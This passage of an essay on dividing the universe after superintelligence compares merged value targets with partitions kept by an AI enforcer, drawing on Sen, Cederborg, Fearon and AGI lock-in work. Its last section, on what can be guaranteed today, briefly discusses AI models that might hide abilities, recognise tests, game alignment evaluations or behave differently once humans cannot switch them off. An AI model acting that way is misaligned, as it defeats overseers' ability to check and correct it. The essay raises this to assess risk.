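A merged goal that weighted A's and B's scores equally would ban gambling, because each galaxy with gambling adds only a thousandth to B's score and subtracts a fiftieth from A's. A would keep its ten galaxies and B would get 81.

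An enforcer of contracts would let A give B galaxies in exchange for an end to the gambling. B's people would lose a total of 9 by giving up gambling, and they would also live without it in any galaxies they received from A. A would have to give up all ten near galaxies for B to break even, since 100 galaxies without gambling are worth 90 to B. A would be left with nothing, which it would prefer to −8.

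| Arrangement | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Even division, no trade, A doesn't mind gambling | 5 | 50 |
| Trade, A doesn't mind gambling | 10 | 90 |
| Trade, A minds, and B's people gamble | −8 | 90 |
| A pays B to stop | 0 | 90 |
| Merged goal bans gambling | 10 | 81 |

Contracts and the merged goal both end the gambling, but they place the burden on different parties. A partition with contracts gives B the right to gamble, so A has to compensate B for giving it up. A merged goal counts A's disapproval without requiring any compensation, so B loses out without having agreed to anything. B therefore has good reason to prefer the partition, while A has good reason to prefer the merged goal.

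Contracts work less well when many people each object a little. Suppose gambling in one galaxy is worth 0.1 to its owner and bothers 1,000 other owners by 0.001 each. Ending it is worth 1 to them in total, but none of them would give the owner 0.1 alone, and each would prefer that the others contribute. A merged goal would add up the objections. Forethought expect superintelligent negotiators to make deals very easy to arrange, which would help, but someone could still refuse to contribute in the hope that the deal would go ahead anyway.

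The economist Amartya Sen found a deeper problem with nosy preferences in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). His example was a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let a lewd neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it.

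1. If each person may decide about his own reading, the neighbour's reading it beats nobody's reading it, because that choice is the neighbour's.
2. Nobody's reading it beats the prude's reading it, because that choice is the prude's.
3. But both men prefer the prude's reading it to the neighbour's reading it.

Sen proved that if people may have any preferences at all, no rule can always respect their unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over one private matter each. When these requirements conflict, every option is worse than one of the others, so there is no best choice. A superintelligence with a full merged target would then have to override either a private choice or a wish that everyone shared.

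A partition respects the private choices, so the neighbour reads the book, although both men would prefer that the prude read it. They could sign a contract for him to do so. Sen later objected that somebody would have to check that the prude was not just pretending to read. An enforcer of such contracts might have to monitor people's private lives very closely.

### Bargaining with people who want others to suffer

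Gambling doesn't physically harm A, and A doesn't want to hurt the gamblers. The danger is greater when some people sincerely want others to suffer, because a method of merging values may treat this wish like any other.

One proposal for CEV, which borrows an idea from Bostrom, gives every person a delegate in an imaginary parliament that bargains and votes on what the AI should do. The delegates must bargain as if a lottery would settle the vote, so that even one vote has some chance of deciding everything. This protects minorities from a narrow majority that could otherwise do anything it liked.

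Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that it also rewards fanatics. Suppose 1 percent of people want everyone else to suffer in hell for ever. Give the best future a score of 1, an empty one 0, and hell −100. For everyone else, the lottery is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than an empty future. The other delegates would therefore give the fanatics every galaxy to avoid the lottery, and might even accept a milder punishment. If the fanatics made up a fraction f of the population, the lottery would be worse than nothing whenever hell was more than (1 − f)/f times as bad as the best future was good. If one person in a million were a fanatic, hell would have to be about a million times as bad. Cederborg argues that a superintelligence could think of something that bad, such as creating vast numbers of minds that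 the victims cared about and then tormenting them.

A rule against threats wouldn't solve this problem, because the fanatics aren't bluffing. In a note added to Arbital's article in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that the problem was more than enough reason not to use a lottery to set the terms of the bargaining.

A partition would give the fanatics 1 percent of the galaxies and no power over their neighbours. They might refuse to sign, but they would have little chance of winning a war. The partition would protect their existing enemies much better than the parliament would, but if the shared target covered only borders, the fanatics could create new victims inside their own share.

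A full merged target could adopt similar protections. Cederborg suggests counting a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's wellbeing or if Steve approves of counting it. The wellbeing exception needs care, because some inquisitors sincerely believed that torture could save a heretic's soul, and A might believe that gambling is bad for gamblers.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has proposed a procedure that removes nosy preferences at first and lets some of them back in later. Let xᵢ be everything that person i experiences, x₋ᵢ what everyone else in the bargain experiences, and y everything else that matters to anyone. Kosoy replaces each person's utility u with

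Dᵢu(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ, y) = the highest value of u(xᵢ, x′, y) over all possible x′

The new function is defined as if the other people already had the experiences person i would like them to have. The people then bargain twice.

1. They bargain using the new functions, and everybody dies if they fail to agree. A's dislike of gambling has no effect, because A's new function imagines B's people doing something else. With the numbers above, A could get its ten galaxies while B's people gambled in the other 90.
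2. They bargain again using their real preferences. If they fail to agree this time, they keep the result of the first round. A can now offer B something to stop gambling, but B can refuse.

In this example, Kosoy's procedure leads to the same bargaining position as a partition with contracts. If every merged goal worked like this, much of the disagreement between thin and full targets would disappear. Kosoy's procedure can also take more account of victims than a borders-only target does. If the parties are people alive today, the experiences of minds created later belong to y, so a wish to protect those minds still counts in the first round.

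The procedure has gaps. One critic asked what would happen if A wanted an experience that contained an exact simulation of B suffering. The new function wouldn't remove that preference, because the simulation would be part of A's own experience. Kosoy hoped a more advanced theory could rule out such cases, but didn't have a finished solution. People could also lie about their preferences to get a better deal. Kosoy suggested giving each person an AI lawyer to whom they would have no reason to lie. Another critic replied that the lawyers would then have the same reason to lie to each other.

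### Lasting deals take longer to reach

Historical evidence about treaties is relevant to both minimal and full targets, though it comes from governments that expected to negotiate again within decades. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) describes states as first bargaining over which deal to adopt and then having to make each other keep it. If they care more about the future, the deal becomes easier to enforce but harder to agree on.

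In Fearon's model, two states both prefer either of two deals to no deal, but disagree about which is better. Each waits for the other to give in, and both lose out while they wait. Let x and y be the value to the first state of the deal it prefers and the deal it doesn't, and c₁ and c₂ what each state loses per year without a deal. If each discounts the future at a rate r per year and neither gives in at once, the average time to agreement is

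(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

In Fearon's example, x = 1, y = 0, both costs are 5, and r = 10 percent. Measured against no deal, the better deal is then worth 20 percent more than the worse one. The average delay is a year, and the two states agree within a year about 63 percent of the time. The delay would be far longer if the parties were very patient.

| Discount rate per year | Average delay if the better deal is worth 20 percent more | Average delay if it is worth about 2 percent more |
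|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 1% | 10 years | 11 months |
| 0.1% | 100 years | 9 years |
| 0.0001% | 100,000 years | 9,200 years |

Patient states have more reason to hold out for a better deal because they lose less by waiting and gain more from the deal. States with little to argue about have less reason to wait. This favours a minimal target, such as a ban on invasion, if the parties can treat it separately from the sizes of their shares, because such a ban may benefit all of them about equally. If a small change in weights could give one party everything, negotiators would have good reason to hold out for that change.

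Fearon also expects faster agreement when a deal covers a shorter period. The parties could therefore start with a temporary peace, or divide only the first tenth of the galaxies. This would help less if they expected to divide the rest in a similar way.

The delays in the table come from the slowest outcomes of a simple model. Real negotiators can usually offer a compromise between two deals. In models where negotiators can do this and know each other's preferences, they tend to agree at once. Uncertainty about preferences can bring the delays back, because a state may hold out to show that it doesn't need a deal. Superintelligent advisers might reduce this uncertainty, but each state would still want as many galaxies as before.

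Fearon found some support for the model in studies of trade, finance and arms talks. Negotiators often deadlocked over who should give way, and seemed less worried about cheating. Two researchers who studied the 1978 Bonn summit on economic policy, for example, found little sign that fear of cheating had hampered the talks. But Fearon warns that governments seldom begin serious talks unless they expect to be able to enforce the deal. These studies are therefore of little help in judging how much fear of cheating would matter in a treaty on superintelligence, which might have no good way to detect it.

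### Few rules can still demand a lot

Most governments keep most of their treaties, usually without much threat of punishment, which might suggest that a thin target would need little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that governments mainly sign treaties that ask little of them. They compare judging cooperation by compliance to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that stops rehearsing may make no more mistakes than before if it switches to easier music.

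A treaty can be called deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would without it. In one model, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5 percent holds if cheating is punished for two periods. A larger cut needs a longer punishment, because cheating becomes more tempting. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

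Downs and colleagues' cases fit this pattern fairly well. SALT II, a 1979 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying gases came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for a country to block its own punishment. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required a lot of its members but had little enforcement, and several countries cheated. One Japanese battleship was 95 percent heavier than Japan had announced. But Downs and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their argument, and they acknowledge that the large arms cuts around the end of the Cold War are harder to explain.

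This evidence weakens the case that a thin target would be easy to accept. A ban on invasion is simple to state, but a country that obeyed it permanently would give up its last resort in any dispute and might have to let inspectors into every weapons factory. One of Neyman's readers doubted that any major nation would agree. A thin target involves few values, but it is deep in Downs and colleagues' sense. A full merged target would be deeper still, since each country would also give up control of its resources.

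Bernauer and colleagues (2013) used more than 200 global environmental treaties to test whether demanding terms deter countries from joining. Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer members. Monitoring and enforcement did not have this effect, and treaties that offered assistance or a way to settle disputes attracted more members. This is mildly encouraging for a shared enforcer, particularly one with a panel to interpret its rules. But a government that signs an environmental treaty risks a fine or some lost trade, and none of these treaties created an agent that could defeat its members' armies. The finding about specific obligations may apply better, because an AI needs precise instructions about copies, weapons and borders, and each detail could give someone a reason to stay out.

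### Moral rules in sixty societies

The parties would settle such details more easily if people everywhere already shared the basic rules. The anthropologist Oliver Curry and two colleagues (2019) looked for shared rules by searching written descriptions of 60 societies from around the world for seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting other people's property.

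They found 962 passages containing a moral judgement of one of these behaviours, and 961 of the judgements were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people could admire someone who stole openly because it showed he wasn't afraid. Not every society's records mentioned all seven behaviours, which may only mean that nobody had written about the missing ones.

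Respect for property is close to what a partition needs, and its wide appeal makes it more plausible that people could accept a thin target for their own reasons. But most of these rules governed life within a group. People who condemn theft from a neighbour may praise a raid on another tribe, and two of the seven behaviours, courage and loyalty to the group, are useful in such a raid. The study didn't test what happens when the rules conflict. A soldier whose superiors order him to seize a neighbouring star would have to choose between obedience and respect for property, and societies that value both may rank them differently. The study also doesn't cover AIs with goals of their own, which might share none of the seven rules.

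## The risks of the enforcer itself

Even a short list of agreed rules needs an agent strong enough to make everyone follow it. Critics of world government think creating such an agent would be riskier than doing without one, and most of their objections apply to machine enforcers as well as human ones.

### Ruling through the enforcer

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. Quoting the chapter on the blog Econlib (2008), he admits that this involves guesswork and says he has never lost a night's sleep over it. He particularly fears that exaggerated worries about doomsday will become the excuse for world government, in which case "unification itself is the greater threat".

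The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century didn't last. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China both became milder after Stalin and Mao died. In a draft he quoted on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether this was luck. He argues that a regime needs successors who still believe in it if it is to outlive its founder. But as long as freer countries exist, the regime must let those successors learn from abroad or fall behind, and what they learn weakens their belief. Caplan therefore most fears technology that solves the succession problem and movement towards world government.

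An AI enforcer wouldn't age, and it would have no rival that could overtake it, so it might keep enforcing its author's rules long after the author had died. The overview *Stable totalitarianism* rates the danger of lasting totalitarian rule as less urgent than some others because a regime would have to take several unlikely steps, starting with gaining power over much of the world. An enforcer would already have that power, so a usurper would only need to capture the enforcer to gain it.

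Nobody could escape a captured enforcer. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* stresses that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" against it. Under a partition, people might be able to move between shares, but every share would have the same enforcer.

Supporters reply that the enforcer should be allowed only to stop invasions and forbidden weapons, with no say over schools, newspapers or religion. Readers of Caplan's 2005 post argued about whether limits like these hold. One thought a carefully planned world federation would be hard to subvert, partly because a would-be dictator would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse. Another answered that governments already disregard their constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects couldn't leave. An AI might be more reliable than officials, who have their own ambitions,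 but only if its makers could check its goals.

Who writes the rules also matters. *How to make the future better* warns that even a democracy could turn autocratic once it no longer needs its people as workers or soldiers, and suggests that several countries develop advanced AI together. Joint control would make it harder for one government to secretly put itself in charge, although the partners could still agree to rule everyone else.

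Bostrom's argument for accepting some of this danger depends on his vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world is much better governed than it is now. In a debate about *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, one commenter quotes his view that the strength of the case for global governance and comprehensive surveillance roughly matches the probability that the hypothesis is true, and adds that Bostrom also discusses the drawbacks.

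A simple formula shows how the two dangers compare. Let v be the probability of a catastrophe that only an enforcer could prevent, t the probability that the enforcer becomes a tyranny, and k how many times worse the tyranny would be than the catastrophe. Building the enforcer does less expected harm than going without when

v > kt

If v is 20 percent and t is 5 percent, the enforcer is worth building unless tyranny would be more than four times as bad as the catastrophe. Some people think endless torture would be far worse than extinction, so they would reject the enforcer even at these odds. Caplan's 5 percent is an estimate for the world in general, and t would probably be higher once an enforcer existed.

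### Rules that nobody can repeal

Forethought call the nightwatchman a lock-in event and say they are glad that no past government could fix its laws indefinitely. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) how AI could let a government do so. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, but not superintelligence.

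An institution run by such AIs could store its founding values digitally, with error correction and copies in many places. It could also store whole minds and ask them how to judge cases the founders hadn't foreseen. Its AI workers wouldn't need the desires for survival, status or sex that distract human staff, and the institution could reset any worker whose values seemed to shift. If it also started with uncontested military and economic power, Finnveden and colleagues think it could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Hostile aliens, the exhaustion of usable energy or a universe-wide physical disaster might end it. They claim that such stability is feasible, not that anyone will choose it.

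Their examples of goals that an institution could preserve this way include a ban on weapons of mass destruction and democratic decision-making. The same methods would also preserve a mistake. If the code failed to protect digital minds, for example, owners could mistreat them for as long as the enforcer lasted. In an extreme version, the institution would halt any reasoning that might change its values, including progress in philosophy, so it might never discover the mistake.

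Forethought would let legitimate authorities amend the code, but it is hard to decide how easy amendment should be. Suppose 200 holders with equal shares must all approve a change, and each independently has a 99 percent chance of supporting a good one. A good change would then pass only 13 percent of the time. If two-thirds were enough, 134 holders could vote to take the shares of the other 66 and make themselves about 50 percent richer. The parties could let majorities change how the enforcer works but not the shares, much as the US Bill of Rights protects some freedoms from ordinary lawmaking. Procedures would then be easier to correct, but an unfair division would still be permanent.

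Amendments can also weaken limits that become inconvenient. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a critic's complaint that the AI company Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance of safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Both sides have a point, and the people in charge of an enforcer's code would face the same choice between keeping commitments and staying flexible, with far more at stake.

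### One design or many

If every nightwatchman were identical, one bug could affect them all, and no colony would be strong enough to resist them. Forethought suggest using very different designs that enforce the same rules. But the more designs there are, the more likely it is that one has a flaw, and one flawed nightwatchman could let a colony destroy everything within its reach.

Imagine 100 colonies, and suppose each design independently has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw.

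| Arrangement | Chance that at least one colony's enforcement fails | Chance that enforcement fails everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| One design in all 100 colonies | 1% | 1% |
| A different design in each colony | 63% | Practically zero |
| The same three designs in every colony, deciding by majority | 0.03% | 0.03% |

On average, one colony loses its enforcement whether the colonies share one design or use 100 different ones. The better choice depends on what a failure would do. If a faulty enforcer only loses or seizes its own colony, different designs are safer because the other colonies survive. If one failure could trigger vacuum decay, a single design is safer because the parties need every enforcer to work.

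Three designs voting together look best in both cases, but only if their flaws are independent. Designers who learned from the same textbooks, or AIs trained on the same data, might all make the same mistake. The designs also have to run on separate hardware, or an attacker who took over the computer could cast all three votes.

### What the enforcer has to watch

A nightwatchman would have to detect attempts to build superweapons, send out spacecraft, or disable its monitoring and enforcement. Forethought think this might require watching every large industrial facility in each star system. *AGI and Lock-in* gives an almost identical list of what a dominant institution would have to watch for to stay in power indefinitely: weapons of mass destruction, competitors of similar strength, and attempts to leave for uninhabited parts of space. People living under this surveillance couldn't tell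 from the inspections alone whether the enforcer was protecting them or entrenching its own power.

Forethought wouldn't trust any government with this power today, because a system that finds terrorists can also find dissidents. It also accepts that even if nobody abused surveillance, it might make the future less valuable for people who consider privacy or self-determination part of a good life.

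One proposed safeguard is to limit what inspectors learn. Under "structured transparency", an inspector would get the answer to a permitted question and nothing more, as in the system for proving that a galaxy contained no torture. This protects the owner only if nobody can secretly change the question. A one-word answer can reveal whether a factory is building a launcher, but it can also reveal whether anyone there opposes the government.

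Nobody knows yet whether the nightwatchman would need to inspect private homes too. It can leave homes and small workshops alone if a near-light-speed probe needs an enormous launcher, but it would have to inspect them if someone could build a launcher in a garage.

### Whether one agency can stay united

Other critics expect an enforcer to fall apart. An agency that oversees many stars has to delegate, and its delegates will face different problems and may come to want different things. The Soviet Communist Party lost power in 1991 without a military defeat. But a reader of Caplan's post on Econlib cited ancient Egypt as a state that lasted for thousands of years because it faced little outside pressure to change.

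Distance makes it harder for an enforcer to stay unified. A nightwatchman in Andromeda can't wait millions of years for advice from Earth, so it has to judge new cases alone. If an AI's values are spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, its experiences there might gradually change them. To guard against this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest that for hard decisions the institution could start fresh copies of the original AI, inform them in different ways, and follow the majority.

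Voting works well against random errors. If each of 101 copies independently has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a case, the chance that most of them do is less than one in a billion billion. Voting doesn't help if a misleading argument convinces most of the copies. Finnveden and colleagues think designers could usually find the cause of such a problem and fix it, and that a very cautious institution could keep its AIs away from the arguments that caused trouble. Avoiding those arguments would keep the enforcer united, but it would also stop it from learning, which makes lock-in worse.

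An enforcer that decayed wouldn't rule forever, but its collapse could be more dangerous than never having built it. The holders might have spent a million years without weapons because they trusted it. If it then split into two factions, only the factions would have armies. The holders could keep some defences of their own, but every weapon they kept would make enforcement harder.

### Courts, markets and elections instead

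*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, Institute for Law & AI, August 2026) proposes relying on markets and democracy rather than radically new institutions. It compares people who worry about the far future to Karl Marx, who identified real dangers in industrialisation, such as falling wages and concentrated wealth, and concluded that capitalism had to end. Liberal countries instead responded with welfare states and limits on monopolies, and wages rose far above their level in Marx's time.

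One of Goldstein and Salib's main arguments is that democracy corrects errors, because voters who notice that things are going badly can vote the government out even if they don't know which policy is best. The ability to do so becomes more valuable if rulers can live for thousands of years. Goldstein and Salib point out that no institution in history has been as dominant as the one described in *AGI and Lock-in*, and that elections, separate branches of government and individual rights help prevent such an institution from emerging. They doubt that people with different values would agree to create it, because contracts and laws already let people make commitments as strong and as long as they want.

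Democracy can also solve a commitment problem. In a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, the poor threaten a revolution and the rich promise to share their wealth. The poor expect the rich to break that promise once the danger has passed, so they revolt anyway. If the rich instead give the poor the vote, ordinary voters set the taxes, and the rich can't easily take the vote back.

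But these institutions seem to need an enforcer too. The vote protects the poor only if somebody would stop a coup by the rich. Goldstein and Salib mention that the United States broke up Standard Oil, which it could do because the company couldn't defy the courts. Their reforms include policing AIs that break the law, settling AIs' disputes, and possibly limiting how fast AIs reproduce, so that nobody can win an election by manufacturing voters. They imagine large regions of a settled universe agreeing on constitutional rules for peaceful relations, but they don't explain who would stop a region that broke the rules.

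*AI Rights for Human Safety*, an earlier article by Salib and Goldstein, has a similar gap. It argues that under present law, humans and AIs would be in a prisoner's dilemma in which each does best by disempowering the other. It proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that both sides could profit from many small deals. Those profits might keep the peace without an enforcer while the two sides needed each other. But a right to sue is worth little if the court can't enforce its judgment against the defendant.

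The strongest argument for the liberal alternative may be that it spreads enforcement among many people. A president who wants to overthrow a constitution needs thousands of soldiers, judges and officials to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Obedient AI soldiers would remove this protection, although Goldstein and Salib think that AIs with goals of their own might also come into conflict with rulers. Such checks are much weaker between countries, and would be weaker still between galaxies. The losers of an election also accept the result partly because they expect another chance to win, which the owner of a conquered galaxy may never get.

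Goldstein and Salib give an example in which a few well-meaning people have a 20 percent chance of seizing power and achieving half of all the value that is physically possible. The expected value of this coup is 10 percent of what is possible. A liberal society that is certain to achieve 45 percent is much better. But if that society had only a 20 percent chance of surviving a war over superintelligence, its expected value would be 9 percent, slightly less than the coup's. Their argument therefore depends on how well liberal institutions would prevent such a war.

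### Trial periods and delay

Supporters of an enforcer could adopt the liberal idea that nobody should hold power without regular review. If the parties reviewed the code every century and had a 10 percent chance each time of repealing a bad rule, they would need 22 reviews for a 90 percent chance of repealing it. That would take 2,200 years, a long time to live under a bad rule but a small part of a million years.

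The parties would have to decide what happens if a review ends in deadlock. If the enforcer's authority expires, the commitment problem returns on a known date, because a holder that has grown strong can refuse to renew the authority and the others have reason to arm before the deadline. If the authority continues, anyone who benefits from a bad rule can keep it by blocking agreement. As a compromise, the parties could let the more intrusive powers, such as inspecting private computers, expire first and keep the locks on launchers in place.

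The parties could also increase the enforcer's authority in stages. It might begin by reporting violations, then control the launchers in one colony, and later in every colony. Each stage would provide some evidence about how the enforcer behaves. The evidence would be weakest for the last stage, though, because an AI that obeys while humans can switch it off may act differently once they can't.

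Delay would give people time to find mistakes before the rules became permanent. Forethought wants any final code to be adopted only after careful reflection. Others have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity might spend centuries working out what is valuable before settling the stars. Goldstein and Salib object that an economy growing at 3 percent a year would be more than 360 times larger after 200 years, so people could not prepare for such a change without first preventing it.

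Their objection is weaker against a pause that stops only interstellar launches, because the solar system has room for centuries of growth. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. Even if energy use grew by 3 percent every year, it would take about a thousand years to match the Sun's output. But the pause would need its own enforcer to stop impatient parties from launching early. That enforcer could be temporary and confined to one solar system.

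### What anyone can guarantee today

All these safeguards depend on the enforcer doing what its code says. Forethought expect that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely defined tasks, but they "would probably oppose" the nightwatchman without strong guarantees that it would enforce only the narrow code.

AI companies can't give such guarantees today. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment in its models is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Misalignment means that an AI pursues goals its makers didn't intend. The company bases this argument on its experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones, and its assessment of their behaviour. It also lists reasons it could be wrong. The models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, or may recognise tests more often than it thinks.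 Their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and some might misbehave only in situations that are hard to find.

Three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

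Their main reason for thinking the models safe can't apply to an enforcer, which must be strong enough to defeat anyone who breaks the rules. The next stage of AI development may also weaken that reason. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive private data, agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

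People who follow this work closely disagree about how trustworthy current models are, but they agree that this trustworthiness is unproven. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. evhub would probably choose the extrapolated wishes of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus over those of a median human. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AIs might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks it is hard to set a confident limit on the risk even for the coming months, whereas a partition might have to last a million years.

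More testing wouldn't close the gap. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in N trials, testers need about 3N trials without a failure. In an earlier example, each nightwatchman could have at most a one in two quintillion chance of ever failing. Confirming that would take six quintillion trials, or about 190,000 years at a million trials per second. Every trial would also have to be realistic enough that the AI couldn't tell it from the real thing.

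A mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says, assuming the hardware works properly. But seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, which people wrote with the proof in mind, while a language model contains billions of numbers produced by training. AIs that write proofs might make much larger systems provable, but they would still need an exact specification, and nobody has written one for "invasion" or "torture".

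Engineers might find it easier to guarantee parts of an enforcer. For example, they could prove that the software in a launcher's lock opens it only for cargo with the enforcer's digital signature. The owners would still have to trust the AI that decided what to sign.
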